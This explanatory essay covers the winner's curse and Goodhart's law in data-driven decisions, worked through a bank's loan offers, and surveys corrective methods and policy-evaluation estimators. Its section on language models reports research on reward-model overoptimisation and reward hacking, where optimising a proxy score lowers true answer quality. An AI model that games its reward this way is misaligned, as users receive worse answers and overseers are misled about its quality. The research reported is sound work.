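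### Tuning a policy on a log

Suppose a bank uses a log to estimate the total gain from each of ten thresholds, then keeps the threshold with the highest estimate. If every threshold's true gain is 0 and each estimate has a typical error of 500, the highest of ten independent estimates would be about 770 on average. The overestimate would be smaller in practice, because neighbouring thresholds select mostly the same applicants and their errors are therefore correlated.

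Smith and Winkler illustrate the difference with two equally good options, whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the analyst picks an option with such an estimate. If the errors are always identical, both estimates are too high half the time and too low the other half, so choosing between them adds no bias. In the example with ten thresholds, a correlation of 0.9 between every pair of errors would cut the inflation from 770 to about 240.

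Tuning a single threshold is therefore fairly safe on a large log. The risk of an inflated estimate grows when the bank also tries different models, waiting times and minimum risks, because the resulting policies select different applicants and their errors are less correlated. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) points to the same inflation when researchers compare several machine-learning models on the same test cases.

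The bias also arises without any search among policies. *The optimizer's curse*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, considers someone who chooses between two actions separately for each of many kinds of case, then adds up the estimated values of the chosen actions. A bank that uses a gain function does this. Suppose 1,000 applicants each have a true effect of 0.05, so that an offer would just break even and the true gain is 0. If the effect scores have a typical error of 0.06, the estimated gains have a typical error of 0.06 × 20 = 1.2. About half of the applicants will have a positive estimated gain. The bank makes offers to them and reports the sum of their estimated gains, about 480, when the true gain is 0.

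With 10,000 such applicants, it would report 4,800. Scoring more applicants doesn't average the errors away, because the bank discards the negative ones each time. Only more accurate scores would reduce the inflation per applicant. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) warns that optimisation can exploit a model's errors even when the model is highly accurate on its training data.

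*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) traces the ordinary winner's curse to optimising a policy and evaluating it on the same historical data. Evaluating the policy on fresh data removes this source of inflation in the estimated gain, but the evaluation can still be biased for other reasons.

### Noisy effect scores in the loan process

The size of the problem depends on how much of the variation in the scores is real. Suppose that the true effects of a second offer average 0 across applicants, with a standard deviation of 0.03, so that the offer puts off as many people as it wins over. The effect scores add an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.06, and both quantities follow a normal distribution. The share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences is then

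0.03² / (0.03² + 0.06²) = 0.0009 / 0.0045 = 0.2

On average, an applicant's true effect is therefore one fifth of the score. A bank that knew this could multiply every score by 0.2, a correction called shrinkage. If it uses the scores without this correction, it gets the following results.

| Applicants who get an offer | Average effect score | Average true effect | Estimated gain per offer | Realised gain per offer |
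|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 0.054 | 0.011 | 0.07 | −0.79 |
| Top 10% | 0.118 | 0.024 | 1.35 | −0.53 |
| Top 1% | 0.179 | 0.036 | 2.58 | −0.28 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.226 | 0.045 | 3.52 | −0.10 |
| Top 0.01% | 0.266 | 0.053 | 4.31 | 0.06 |

Stricter selection improves the result in every row, because applicants with higher scores do respond better on average. But it also widens the gap between the estimated and the realised gain, from 1.88 per offer for the top 10% to 2.86 for the top 1%. The loss per offer roughly halves as selection tightens, but a manager who saw only the gap would think the policy was getting worse.

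Under the gain function, the bank would make an offer to everyone with a score above 0.05, the break-even effect. Out of 100,000 applicants, about 22,800 have such a score. The bank would expect a total gain of about 17,700 but lose about 14,700. About 4,800 applicants have a true effect above 0.05, and offers to exactly those people would earn about 1,200, but the scores are too noisy to identify them. Selecting only the top 0.01% is profitable, but the bank would make just ten offers and gain less than 1 in total.

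### When stricter selection does harm

In this example, the bank can always improve the gain per offer by being choosier. With other kinds of error, the gain stops improving at some point, or falls. El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that the outcome depends mainly on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger (the tail of the error distribution).

In an invented example, half of the applicants are responders, for whom an offer has an effect of 0.10 and a gain of 1. The other half don't respond, so an offer to them loses its cost of 1. Making offers to everyone therefore has a gain of 0. To reach a score of 0.30, a responder needs an error of 0.20 and a non-responder one of 0.30. The mix of people above a high threshold therefore depends on how much rarer the larger error is. The next table gives the realised gain per offer for four kinds of error. The errors in the first three rows have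 a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.06.

| Errors in the effect score | Minimum score 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.83 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Exponential | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Power law | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Normal, but twice as large for non-responders | 0.42 | 0.00 | −0.87 | −1.00 |

With normal errors, an error above 0.20 is about 1,500 times as common as one above 0.30, so nearly everyone with a score over 0.30 is a responder. With exponential errors, the smaller error is 5.3 times as common as one that is larger by 0.10, wherever the bank sets the minimum score. Raising that minimum beyond 0.10 then excludes responders and non-responders in equal proportion, so the gain does not change.

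A power law has a much thicker tail. The errors in the table follow the power law that El-Mhamdi and Hoang use in their graphs, in which doubling the size of a large error makes it about 11 times less likely. An error above 0.20 is only 2.2 times as common as one above 0.30. As the threshold rises, a score gives less information about the applicant, and the gain falls back toward 0, the result of choosing at random. In the last row, non-responders have larger errors, perhaps because the log contains few people like them. Almost all of the highest scores then belong to non-responders, on whom an offer is wasted.

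El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak if the correlation between the measure and the goal among the selected options falls to zero, and strong if it turns negative. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) also consider what happens to the average value of the goal as the threshold keeps rising, and distinguish four outcomes.

| Outcome | What happens as the threshold rises | Example |
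|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | The measure stays correlated with the goal, which approaches its maximum | A few customers are worth thousands, and errors rarely exceed 10 |
| Benign | The correlation fades, but the goal still approaches its maximum | Normal errors |
| Weak | The average goal stays below some level short of its maximum | Exponential or power-law errors |
| Strong | The goal approaches its minimum | Larger errors for non-responders |

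The two papers therefore use "strong" differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang count power-law errors as strong because, among the selected applicants, a higher score goes with a lower true effect. Under the later definition these errors are weak, because the gain ends up at the average for all applicants rather than at the minimum. A fall from 0.81 to 0.24 harms a bank under either definition.

Whether a thick-tailed error does harm depends on the goal's own tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that when the error and the goal both follow power laws, the correlation between measure and goal among the top options becomes almost perfect if the goal has the thicker tail, and negative if the error does. They also give a rough limit on how selective to be when errors have thick tails. With a correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal, they advise against selecting fewer than the top 49%, and selecting the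 top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. The limit doesn't apply to normal errors, as in the earlier loan example, where selecting the top 0.01% still helps although the correlation is only 0.45. It can also be far too strict for power-law errors. In one of their own cases, where the goal also follows a power law, the harm begins only around the top one in four million.

These results assume that errors are independent of the goal, an assumption that Majka and El-Mhamdi drop. They show that if goal and error are both normal and the goal varies more than the error, stricter selection keeps raising the goal however the two are correlated. In the loan example, the errors in the effect scores vary twice as much as the true effects, so selection helped only because the errors were independent. By the paper's formula, selection would do harm if the correlation between error and true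 effect were below −0.5. At a correlation of −0.75, moving from the top 10% to the top 1% would raise the estimated gain per offer from 0.49 to 1.26 and lower the realised gain from −1.37 to −1.57. This could happen if an effect model mostly measured risk, and so gave its highest scores to customers who had already decided to leave and found another call annoying.

Dependence between the error and the goal can even reverse the usual pattern, in which heavier-tailed errors do more harm. In another of Majka and El-Mhamdi's examples, large errors go together with low values of the goal, and the goal falls faster when the error's tail is thinner. Judging whether a score is safe to optimise therefore requires knowing which cases have the large errors, as well as the shape of the error distribution.

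El-Mhamdi and Hoang add a simulation in which the errors come from a wrong assumption about people. An algorithm recommends content to a user, asks whether the next item should be higher or lower on some scale, and adjusts. The user's taste drifts toward whatever the user has already seen, and the measure underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 settings of the algorithm, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal. The best setting scored 56,539 on the goal, while the one with the highest measure scored 986. The researchers don't consider such a simple model compelling evidence about real systems, but it does show that a correlation of 0.8 across all options does little to prevent a bad result when someone picks the option with the highest measure.

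### Simulated environments and a limit on phone calls

A score can also mislead an optimiser without any random error, because it weights outcomes differently from the goal. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, tested how often this happens. In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy that collects as much reward as possible. They used small simulated worlds, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, grids with a cliff to avoid, branching trees, and worlds of up to 512 states with random transitions between them. In each world, they drew a true reward at random and blended it with another random reward to make ten proxies, some close to the true reward and some far from it. They then optimised each proxy more and more strongly and recorded the true reward.

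The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The researchers calculated the policies almost exactly, so learning errors can't explain the falls. We can't infer much from this percentage about how often real systems fail, because it includes falls of any size and depends on which proxies the researchers chose. A fall was less likely when the proxy was close to the true reward.

Their explanation is geometric. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, so the possible policies form a solid with flat faces. A reward function corresponds to a direction in that space. An optimiser starts inside the solid and moves in the proxy's direction. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's, the true reward rises too. When the optimiser reaches a face, it can't continue straight ahead, so it slides along the face in whichever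 direction still raises the proxy, which may lower the true reward.

A bank with staff for ten calls a day illustrates the same geometry in two dimensions. Suppose it estimates a gain of 3 for each call to a car-loan applicant and 2 for each call to a home-loan applicant, but the true gains are 1 and 2. Starting from zero, the bank adds three car calls for every two home calls until it reaches its limit at six car calls and four home calls. The estimated gain has then risen from 0 to 26 and the true gain from 0 to 14. From there, the bank can raise its estimate only by replacing home calls with car calls. Each replacement adds 1 to the estimated gain and subtracts 1 from the true gain. With ten car calls, the estimated gain is 30 and the true gain is 10.

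The true gain falls only because the bank ranks the two kinds of call wrongly. If car calls were truly worth more than home calls, the replacements would help, even if every estimate were wrong. The wrong ranking did no harm while staff were idle. It became harmful once the bank reached its limit on calls, because more calls of one kind then meant fewer of the other. Karwowski and colleagues show that stopping optimisation before this point can prevent the fall, but gives up some reward.

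### Scores for the answers of language models

Developers of language models have measured the rise and fall closely. They train a reward model on comparisons between pairs of answers to predict which answers people prefer, then steer the language model toward answers with high predicted scores. The simplest method is best-of-N, in which the language model generates N answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. This selects among answers in the same way that Smith and Winkler's example selects among options.

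*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of how optimising an estimate can favour errors. Three possible answers have true values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model's score combines true value with an irrelevant feature that is strong in the worst answer, so the answers score 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The worst answer scores highest, but suppose it is rare, with the language model giving the three answers 50%, 48% and 2% of the time. The scores then have a correlation of 0.88 with the true values, and best-of-N gives these results.

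| Answers to choose from | Average score of the chosen answer | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| 16 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

With four answers to choose from, the developer mostly avoids the mediocre one. With 100, the rare bad answer appears 87% of the time and is chosen whenever it appears. Going from 16 to 100 answers raises the average score by only 0.01 and lowers the true value by 0.29.

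In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton found a curve of this shape in language models. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its preferences, and optimised against those. The gold score rose, then declined. The decline was milder with larger reward models and more training data, but they found no simple formula for the effect of data.

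Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons used in training, and K measures how far the optimised model may move from its usual answers, then

attainable improvement ≈ constant × √(the smaller of log M and K)

For best-of-N, K is about log N − 1 when N is large, so choosing among more answers helps only until K reaches roughly log M. Beyond that point, the developer needs more comparisons, and many more for each further improvement. By this formula, 500 times as many comparisons raise the ceiling by only about 40%.

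They tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they chose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts and recorded the highest gold score reached at any N. With the smallest reward model and error-free comparisons, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks. Replacing the square root of M with log M explained 99.0%, which is too close to distinguish the two, although the square root fitted better for the larger reward models. Growth in proportion to M explained only 57.1%. These results are strong evidence that returns from more data diminish sharply, but weaker evidence for the exact curve. The theory predicts a ceiling on the gold score, which explains why improvement stops but not why the score later falls. Another model's preferences stood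 in for people's throughout, and the researchers leave a test with human judges to future work.

The decline also appears when developers replace the reward model with a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. In its medical experiment, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a language model against one rubric score and tracked a separate gold score on unfamiliar, harder questions. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240. By step 600, the training score had reached 72% and its lead over the gold score had grown from 29 to 44 points, which puts the gold score at about 28%. Most of the increase came from the inflated training score, as in the loan example, but here the true result also got worse. In a similar experiment on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

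Researchers disagree about whether such a decline is inevitable. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, finds that the true reward rises and then falls across training with a reward model, training directly on preferences, and selection among finished answers. It describes this pattern as inevitable for a broad class of selection methods. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) argues in response that an imperfect score doesn't force any one curve, since an equal error for every answer doesn't change the ranking. It cites work by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) in which, depending on the conditions, the true reward improves throughout, rises and then falls, falls from the start, or falls and then recovers. The results on tails and dependence also support the view that a decline isn't inevitable, though it is common because errors often favour particular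 kinds of answer.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a highly capable optimiser with a fixed, slightly wrong objective ends in catastrophe, while random behaviour is safe and the right amount of capability yields good outcomes. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate in advance the point at which further optimisation becomes harmful, and that developers of general-purpose AI should therefore accept a limit on optimisation.

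Maier and colleagues are right about someone who has only the scores, because a high score doesn't show how much of it is error. But Aouad and colleagues found the peak for each of their reward models by comparing the results at many levels of selection with the gold score. A bank can do the same by making offers at several thresholds and counting the loans, since it loses only a few customers if a threshold is too high. Maier and colleagues, however, are concerned with systems for which passing the turning point once could be irreversible.

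## Limiting how far the optimiser can exploit errors

A bank that can count loans at every threshold will find the best threshold by experience. If it can't, it has to limit in advance how much an error in the scores can influence its choice. Every way of doing this relies on an assumption about the errors and reduces the gain if the scores were right.

### Shrinking the effect scores

Shrinkage pulls each effect score toward the average effect:

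corrected effect = average effect + share × (score − average effect)

The share is the fraction of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in effect. In the loan example with noisy effect scores, the share was one fifth and the average effect was 0. An applicant then needs a raw score of at least 0.25 for the expected effect to reach the break-even value of 0.05, and only about one applicant in 10,000 scores that high. If the average effect were 0.04, a raw score of 0.09 would be enough, so the bank needs to know the average as well as the share.

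Using one share for everyone changes how many offers the bank makes, but not how applicants rank. The ranking can change when some scores are more precise than others. Suppose one applicant scores 0.12 with a typical error of 0.09, because the log contains few people like her, and another scores 0.10 with a typical error of 0.02. If true effects average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.03, their shares are 0.10 and 0.69. The corrected effects are 0.012 and 0.069, and only the second applicant gets an offer.

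To estimate the share, the bank can subtract the variation that noise should produce from the variation it observes. In the example, that leaves 0.0045 − 0.0036 = 0.0009, or one fifth of the total. The result is sensitive to the assumed error. A bank that put the typical error at 0.05 would calculate a share of 0.44 and make offers to everyone with a score above about 0.11. Out of 100,000 applicants, it would make about 4,700 offers, expect a gain of 1,150 and lose about 2,050, which is still far less than the 14,700 it would lose without shrinkage. A bank that put the error at 0.067 would find almost no real variation and make no offers, which costs little here but would cost a lot if the true effects were larger.

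A randomised trial gives a more direct estimate of the share. The bank measures the effects in the higher-scoring and lower-scoring halves of its applicants, then divides the difference between them by the difference that the scores predicted. In the student-aid experiment, this ratio was about 55% to 79%. In the loan example, the scores predict a difference of 0.107 and the true difference is 0.021. Even a trial with 20,000 applicants could easily measure a difference anywhere from −0.006 to 0.049, which would put the estimated share between −0.06 and 0.46. A bank with weak scores will therefore rarely know its share precisely. Applying a single share to all scores also works better for normal errors than for thick-tailed ones, because with thick-tailed errors the highest scores need the most shrinkage.

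Many machine-learning models already shrink their predictions, a practice called regularisation, but this can cause the kind of error it is meant to reduce. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* explains that it pushes estimates toward zero where data are scarce, and that an optimiser can exploit this bias. Suppose 60% of a group of customers leave whether or not they get an offer, and the log contains 1,000 without an offer and 10 with one. A model shrinks each prediction as if it had seen ten more customers, all of whom stayed. It puts the risk of leaving at 600/1,010 = 0.59 without an offer and 6/20 = 0.30 with one. This gives an effect score of 0.29 and an estimated gain of 4.9, but the true gain is −1. The model still predicts the log well overall, because hardly anyone in it got an offer. Shrinking the difference between the two predictions, rather than each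 prediction separately, avoids this error.

### Filters for uncertain predictions

Instead of correcting scores, a bank can ignore cases where its model is unsure. In *When to intervene?*, Shoush and Dumas train the risk model several times from different random starting points and average the predictions. They measure uncertainty by the entropy of the average risk p, on a scale from 0 to 1:

uncertainty = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

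Uncertainty can arise because the outcome is hard to predict or because the models have too little relevant data. If every model predicts 0.5, both outcomes are probably about equally likely. If half of the models predict 0.1 and half predict 0.9, they disagree, perhaps because the log contains few similar cases. The average is 0.5 in both situations, so the filter treats them the same way.

Because the measure depends only on the average risk, the filter is equivalent to a stricter risk threshold. Among cases with a risk above 0.5, an uncertainty below 0.75 means a risk above about 0.79. In the earlier table of loan applications, the filter would keep D and E but exclude A, which had the highest gain, and B.

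Shoush and Dumas report that, on the loan log, the filter raised the total gain and reduced the number of treated cases when more than 80% of resources were available. Stricter limits of 0.5 and 0.25 reduced that number further but didn't change the gain per case much. Comparing each case's gain now with its expected gain at the next step helped more than the filter did. But these totals are again calculated as if the effect scores were accurate, so they can't show whether the filter avoided errors in those scores.

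*Intervening With Confidence* (Shoush and Dumas, 2022) uses a filter based on conformal prediction, which replaces a risk score with a set of plausible outcomes. In the simplest version, the bank sets aside some past cases for calibration. For each one, it calculates 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome, so a high value means the model was badly wrong. With 99 such cases and a target of 80%, the bank takes the 80th smallest value. If this is 0.7, an outcome stays in the set when its predicted probability is at least 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. For a customer with a risk of 0.72, only the bad outcome remains, and the bank considers an offer. For a customer with a risk of 0.60, both outcomes remain, and the bank does nothing. The filter is another risk threshold, but its level is calculated from the calibration cases.

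The method comes with a guarantee:

probability that the set contains the actual outcome ≥ 1 − α

Here α is the significance level, 0.2 in the example. The guarantee requires new cases to resemble the calibration cases, and it holds on average over all sets, not specifically for those that lead to an offer. For example, out of 1,000 sets, 800 might contain both outcomes and be right automatically, while the other 200 contain only the bad outcome and are all wrong. A second version, more useful to the bank, calibrates good and bad outcomes separately. It ensures that at most 20% of customers whose cases end well get a set without the good outcome.

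The levels Shoush and Dumas used give a weaker guarantee than the word "confidence" suggests. They chose the levels that produced the most sets containing only the bad outcome. For the two versions above, these were 0.2 on BPIC2017 and 0.4 on BPIC2012, an older log of 13,087 loan applications. For a third, "adaptive" version, the level was 0.9 on both logs. The guaranteed coverage is one minus the level, so it is 80%, 60% and 10% respectively. In a 2023 workshop version of the paper, Shoush and Dumas say that the level should reflect how cautious the user is, but they recommend the same levels for cautious users.

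On BPIC2012, all three versions raised the total gain, especially when resources were scarce. On BPIC2017, the adaptive version raised it, while the other two did about as well as the older methods when resources were scarce. The conformal filters also directed more of the interventions to cases that had ended badly. This shows that they predicted risk better, but not that the interventions would have helped.

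A bank can be certain of a customer's risk and still know almost nothing about the effect of an offer. An error in the 2022 paper's worked example, from an unemployment office, illustrates this. The case with the highest gain has a risk of 0.7, passes the conformal filter and has an effect of 6. With a bad outcome costing 10 and an intervention costing 5, the paper calculates a gain of 6 × 10 − 5 = 55. But it defines effects in percentage points, so the gain should be 0.06 × 10 − 5 = −4.4. The filter can't catch this error because it checks only the risk. The 2023 version leaves conformal prediction of the effect to future work. That is harder because calibration needs the true effect for past cases, which no log records.

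### Choosing the highest lower bound

The bank can apply the same caution directly to the gain by choosing the option with the highest value of

estimated gain − k × standard error

The standard error is the typical error of the estimate. Setting k to 0 gives the usual rule of taking the highest estimate. *Policy Learning with Confidence* (Chernozhukov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) sets k high enough that, with 95% probability, no option's estimate exceeds its true gain by more than k standard errors. The true gain of the chosen option is then at least its lower bound (the estimate minus k standard errors) with 95% probability, even though the bank chose the option because its bound was the highest. For independent estimates, k is about 1.6 with one option, 2.0 with two and 3.9 with 1,000.

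Suppose the bank can waive a fee or lower the interest rate, and each costs 1. Staff have rarely waived fees, so the bank can use the log to compare only 25 customers who received a waiver with 25 who did not.

| Action | Customers with and without it | Estimated effect | Estimated gain | Standard error | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waive the fee | 25 and 25 | 0.20 | 3.0 | 2.8 | −2.5 |
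| Lower the rate | 1,000 and 1,000 | 0.15 | 2.0 | 0.45 | 1.1 |

The fee waiver has the higher estimate, but its lower bound is much worse, so the bank lowers the rate. If the waiver really gains 3, the bank gives up 1 per customer, and it may never find out, because it stops collecting evidence about waivers.

Shrinkage leads to the same choice if the bank knows that the true gains of such actions average 1 with a standard deviation of 1. The corrected gains are then about 1.2 for the waiver and 1.8 for the lower rate. Shrinkage gives the best result on average when that mean and standard deviation are right. The lower bound gives its guarantee without them, but a bank that uses it will pass over some options that are probably better.

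Chernozhukov and colleagues apply their cautious rule to 14 American social programmes, using estimates of the benefit per dollar of net government spending. Among those for adults over 25, "wrap-around" services had the highest estimate, 1.39, with a standard error of 1.11. Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, had an estimate of 1.16 for single adults in Oregon, with a standard error of 0.04. The usual rule would spend everything on wrap-around services, with a lower bound of −2.14. The cautious rule puts 97% into Medicaid and nearly all the rest into job training, with a lower bound of 1.04. Based only on the estimates for wrap-around services and Medicaid, though, wrap-around services still have about a 58% chance of being better.

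For younger people, the rule splits the money almost equally between the preschool programme Head Start and a college grant. This lowers the estimated benefit from 1.84 to 1.64 but raises the lower bound from 0.48 to 0.76, because the errors of two independent estimates partly cancel out. The standard errors, which the researchers inferred from published ranges, cover only statistical uncertainty and not, for example, uncertainty about how to forecast the children's later earnings.

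The researchers also prove a limit on regret, which depends on how precisely the best option was measured under their rule, but on the least precisely measured option under the usual rule. Pessimism therefore protects a bank best when the bank has tested its good options well but not its bad ones.

### Gains that the log can confirm

A policy that resembles past practice is easier to evaluate, so the bank can also penalise distance from the logging policy:

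estimated gain − λ × distance from the logging policy

A higher λ keeps the new policy closer to the old one. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* derives a distance of this kind from the way a bank would later test its policy. The test uses inverse propensity weighting, which relies on logged cases where staff happened to do what the new policy prescribes, and gives more weight to those where staff rarely did so. For a single type of offer, the variance of the estimated improvement per customer is

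variance = sum over customers of [noise × (new chance of an offer − old chance)²] / (number of customers)²

Noise is high for customers whose outcomes vary widely and for those to whom staff almost always or almost never made an offer. The z-score is the improvement divided by its standard error, and it must reach about 2 to pass the usual test of statistical significance. To get the highest expected z-score, the bank changes each customer's chance of an offer in proportion to that customer's effect divided by their noise, and stops when the first customer reaches 0% or 100%.

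In a hypothetical log, staff made offers at random to half of 100 applicants for small loans and half of 100 applicants for large ones. An offer gains 1 on average in both groups, but results have a standard deviation of 2 for small loans and 20 for large ones. (The calculation assumes that the analyst first centres the results around zero.)

| Policy | Chance of an offer, small loans | Chance of an offer, large loans | Expected improvement | Expected z-score |
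|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected gain | 100% | 100% | 100 | 0.5 |
| Highest z-score | 100% | 50.5% | 50.5 | 2.5 |

The second policy has a good chance of passing the test, but the bank gives up about half of the improvement by choosing it. Other policies lie between these two, and those with a higher expected gain have a lower z-score. The method also gives a formula for the highest expected z-score any policy could reach on a log. If this maximum is well below 2, the bank should collect more data before looking for a policy.

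The method assumes that the bank knows or can estimate each customer's chance of an offer under the old policy, that this chance was never 0% or 100%, and that the log records every confounder. The bank must also estimate the effects and the noise from separate training data, so prediction errors can still lead it to a poor policy. In the paper's simulations, the method found improvements that passed the test where ordinary optimisation failed. But any penalty on distance also preserves past practice, so if staff have always neglected the customers who would benefit most, the new policy will largely neglect them too.

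### Simpler policies, early stopping and quantilisation

A bank can also give the optimiser fewer choices, for instance by making one decision for a whole group of applicants. In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants for whom an offer just breaks even, deciding case by case produced a false gain of about 480. If the bank decides once for each group of 100 and the errors are independent, they largely average out and the false gain falls to about 48. But the bank can then no longer distinguish applicants within a group, so it gains nothing from a group made up equally of the responders and non-responders described earlier. Merging similar interventions works the same way. The bank has to fix the groups in advance, because trying many groupings and keeping the best one inflates the estimates again.

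Early stopping means optimising in steps and stopping when the true result no longer improves. In the example of ten phone calls a day, this would keep the true gain at 14 instead of letting it fall to 10. The bank needs some measure of the true gain to do this, or at least a limit on how wrong its estimates can be. If the measure is noisy, the bank may stop too soon or too late.

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisation in 2016 for cases where nobody can check the true result on the way. A quantiliser ranks the options by estimated value and picks one at random from the best fraction q, instead of taking the top one. The options must come from a source that is reasonably safe, such as the policies that experienced staff might propose. The expected harm then has a limit:

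expected harm ≤ expected harm of a random option / q

Suppose one of 1,000 proposed policies contains a coding error that makes it disastrous and also gives it the highest estimate. An optimiser is certain to choose it. A bank that picks at random from the top 10% has a 1% chance of choosing it, ten times the chance under a purely random choice. However, picking this way usually means accepting a policy with a lower estimate. If the estimates follow a normal distribution, the best of 1,000 is about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, while the top 10% average about 1.8 above it. Repetition also weakens the protection, since a bank that draws a new policy this way every week for 100 weeks has a 63% chance of picking the disastrous one at least once.

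Quantilisation and early stopping are suited to cases where errors get worse at the top of the ranking. They do harm in the loan example with normal errors, where only the strictest selection made a profit. In that example, the bank should shrink its scores and be more selective.

### Errors that remain

None of these methods corrects for an unrecorded confounder. Suppose the log of keen and lukewarm applicants, with its false effect of 24 percentage points, held 100,000 customers with a second offer and 100,000 without, in the same proportions. The standard error of the effect would be only 0.002, and even a lower bound on the gain would be about 3.7 per offer, although the true gain is −1. Shrinkage would leave the average effect at 0.24, and the result would easily pass a significance test.

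Choosing the wrong outcome to optimise is just as hard to detect. The bank that lost money had a perfect model of acceptance, so it had no estimation error for shrinkage to correct and no uncertainty to penalise. A penalty on distance from the old policy could reduce its loss by moving fewer offers to price-comparers, but the bank would still be optimising acceptances instead of profit.

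## Estimating the gain of a policy from historical logs

A bank that has chosen a policy still has to estimate what it would achieve. The log doesn't contain the outcomes that customers would have had if the policy had treated them differently than staff did, and analysts have three main ways to deal with this. Each estimates the policy's value, which here means the share of customers who would take the loan under the policy. Comparing that value with the share of the same customers who would take the loan without offers gives the effect, which the gain function converts into money.

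### Three estimators

Model-based evaluation fills in the missing outcomes with predictions:

value = average prediction for each customer under the action that the policy chooses

Inverse propensity weighting needs no predictions. It uses only the customers for whom the logged action matches the policy's, and gives more weight to those for whom that action was rare:

value = (1 / number of customers) × sum over matching customers of (outcome / chance of the logged action)

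The outcome is 1 if the customer took the loan and 0 if not. If staff made offers to one in ten customers of a given kind, each customer who got an offer is given a weight of ten, to represent ten customers of that kind. Analysts often divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of customers, which keeps the estimate between 0 and 1.

The doubly robust estimator starts from the model-based value and corrects it with the model's errors on the matching customers:

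value = model-based value + (1 / number of customers) × sum over matching customers of ((outcome − prediction) / chance of the logged action)

We can compare the three on a new log of 1,000 applicants, half keen and half lukewarm. As before, 80% of the keen and 40% of the lukewarm accept, with or without a second offer. This time the log records keenness, and staff picked one applicant in ten at random for an offer. By chance they picked 60 keen applicants, of whom 48 accepted, and 40 lukewarm ones, of whom 16 accepted. The bank wants to know what would happen if everyone got an offer. Its model overestimates acceptance, predicting 90% for keen applicants and 50% for lukewarm ones.

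| Estimator | Calculation | Estimated acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based | (500 × 0.9 + 500 × 0.5) / 1,000 | 0.70 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 64 × 10 / 1,000 | 0.64 |
| Doubly robust | 0.70 + (64 − 74) × 10 / 1,000 | 0.60 |

The model predicted 74 acceptances among the 100 applicants with an offer. The true acceptance rate is 60% with or without an offer, so an offer has no effect and loses its cost of 1. The model-based value implies an effect of 0.10 and a gain of 1 per offer. Weighting gives 0.64 because staff happened to pick too many keen applicants. The doubly robust estimate avoids both errors, but it matches the truth exactly only because the two groups accepted at their true rates.

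The estimator is called "doubly robust" because it is right on average if either the probabilities of the logged actions or the outcome model is correct. If the probabilities are correct, the correction removes the model's error on average, however bad the model is. If the model is correct, its errors average zero, so wrong probabilities don't bias the estimate. If both are wrong, the estimate can be biased.

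Weighting and the doubly robust correction also need overlap, because without it the log has no matching customers for some of the policy's actions. The bank still has to evaluate the policy on fresh records to avoid the ordinary winner's curse.

### The price of weighting

Suppose a policy would make offers to 1,000 customers, and staff made offers to 100 of them at random. The weighted estimate then depends on the outcomes of those 100. If about half of them accept, its standard error is

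√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05

This is as large as the break-even effect. A 95% range extends about 0.10 in each direction, or 2 in gain per offer, so an estimated gain of 1 is compatible with anything from a loss of 1 to a gain of 3. The bank would need 1,600 logged offers to cut the standard error to a quarter of its size.

The doubly robust estimator reduces this noise only as far as the model can predict what individual customers do. In the example above, knowing who is keen lowers the standard error only from 0.049 to 0.045, because even keen customers sometimes decline.

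Rare actions make the noise worse. A customer whose logged action had a 1% chance of being chosen gets a weight of 100, so in a log of 1,000 customers, her decision alone moves the basic weighted estimate by 10 percentage points. Having many possible actions also adds noise. If an agency sent each of 1,000 people to one of 43 places at random with equal chances, only about 23 of them will have gone where a new policy would send them.

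Model-based evaluation gives a prediction for every customer, and the total hardly changes when the analyst retrains the model. That stability makes the method attractive even when the total is wrong.

### How an accurate model can predict a false gain

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, by Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and Bryce McLaughlin, looks at how often researchers rely on model-based evaluation. The three researchers searched *Management Science* from 2015 to 2024 for papers that estimate a model, use it to optimise a decision and present the improvement as a main result. A language model screened 875 titles and abstracts, and the researchers then read 111 papers. Of the 55 that met these criteria, 53 used model-based evaluation, and 35 of those evaluated the policy with the same model used to choose it.

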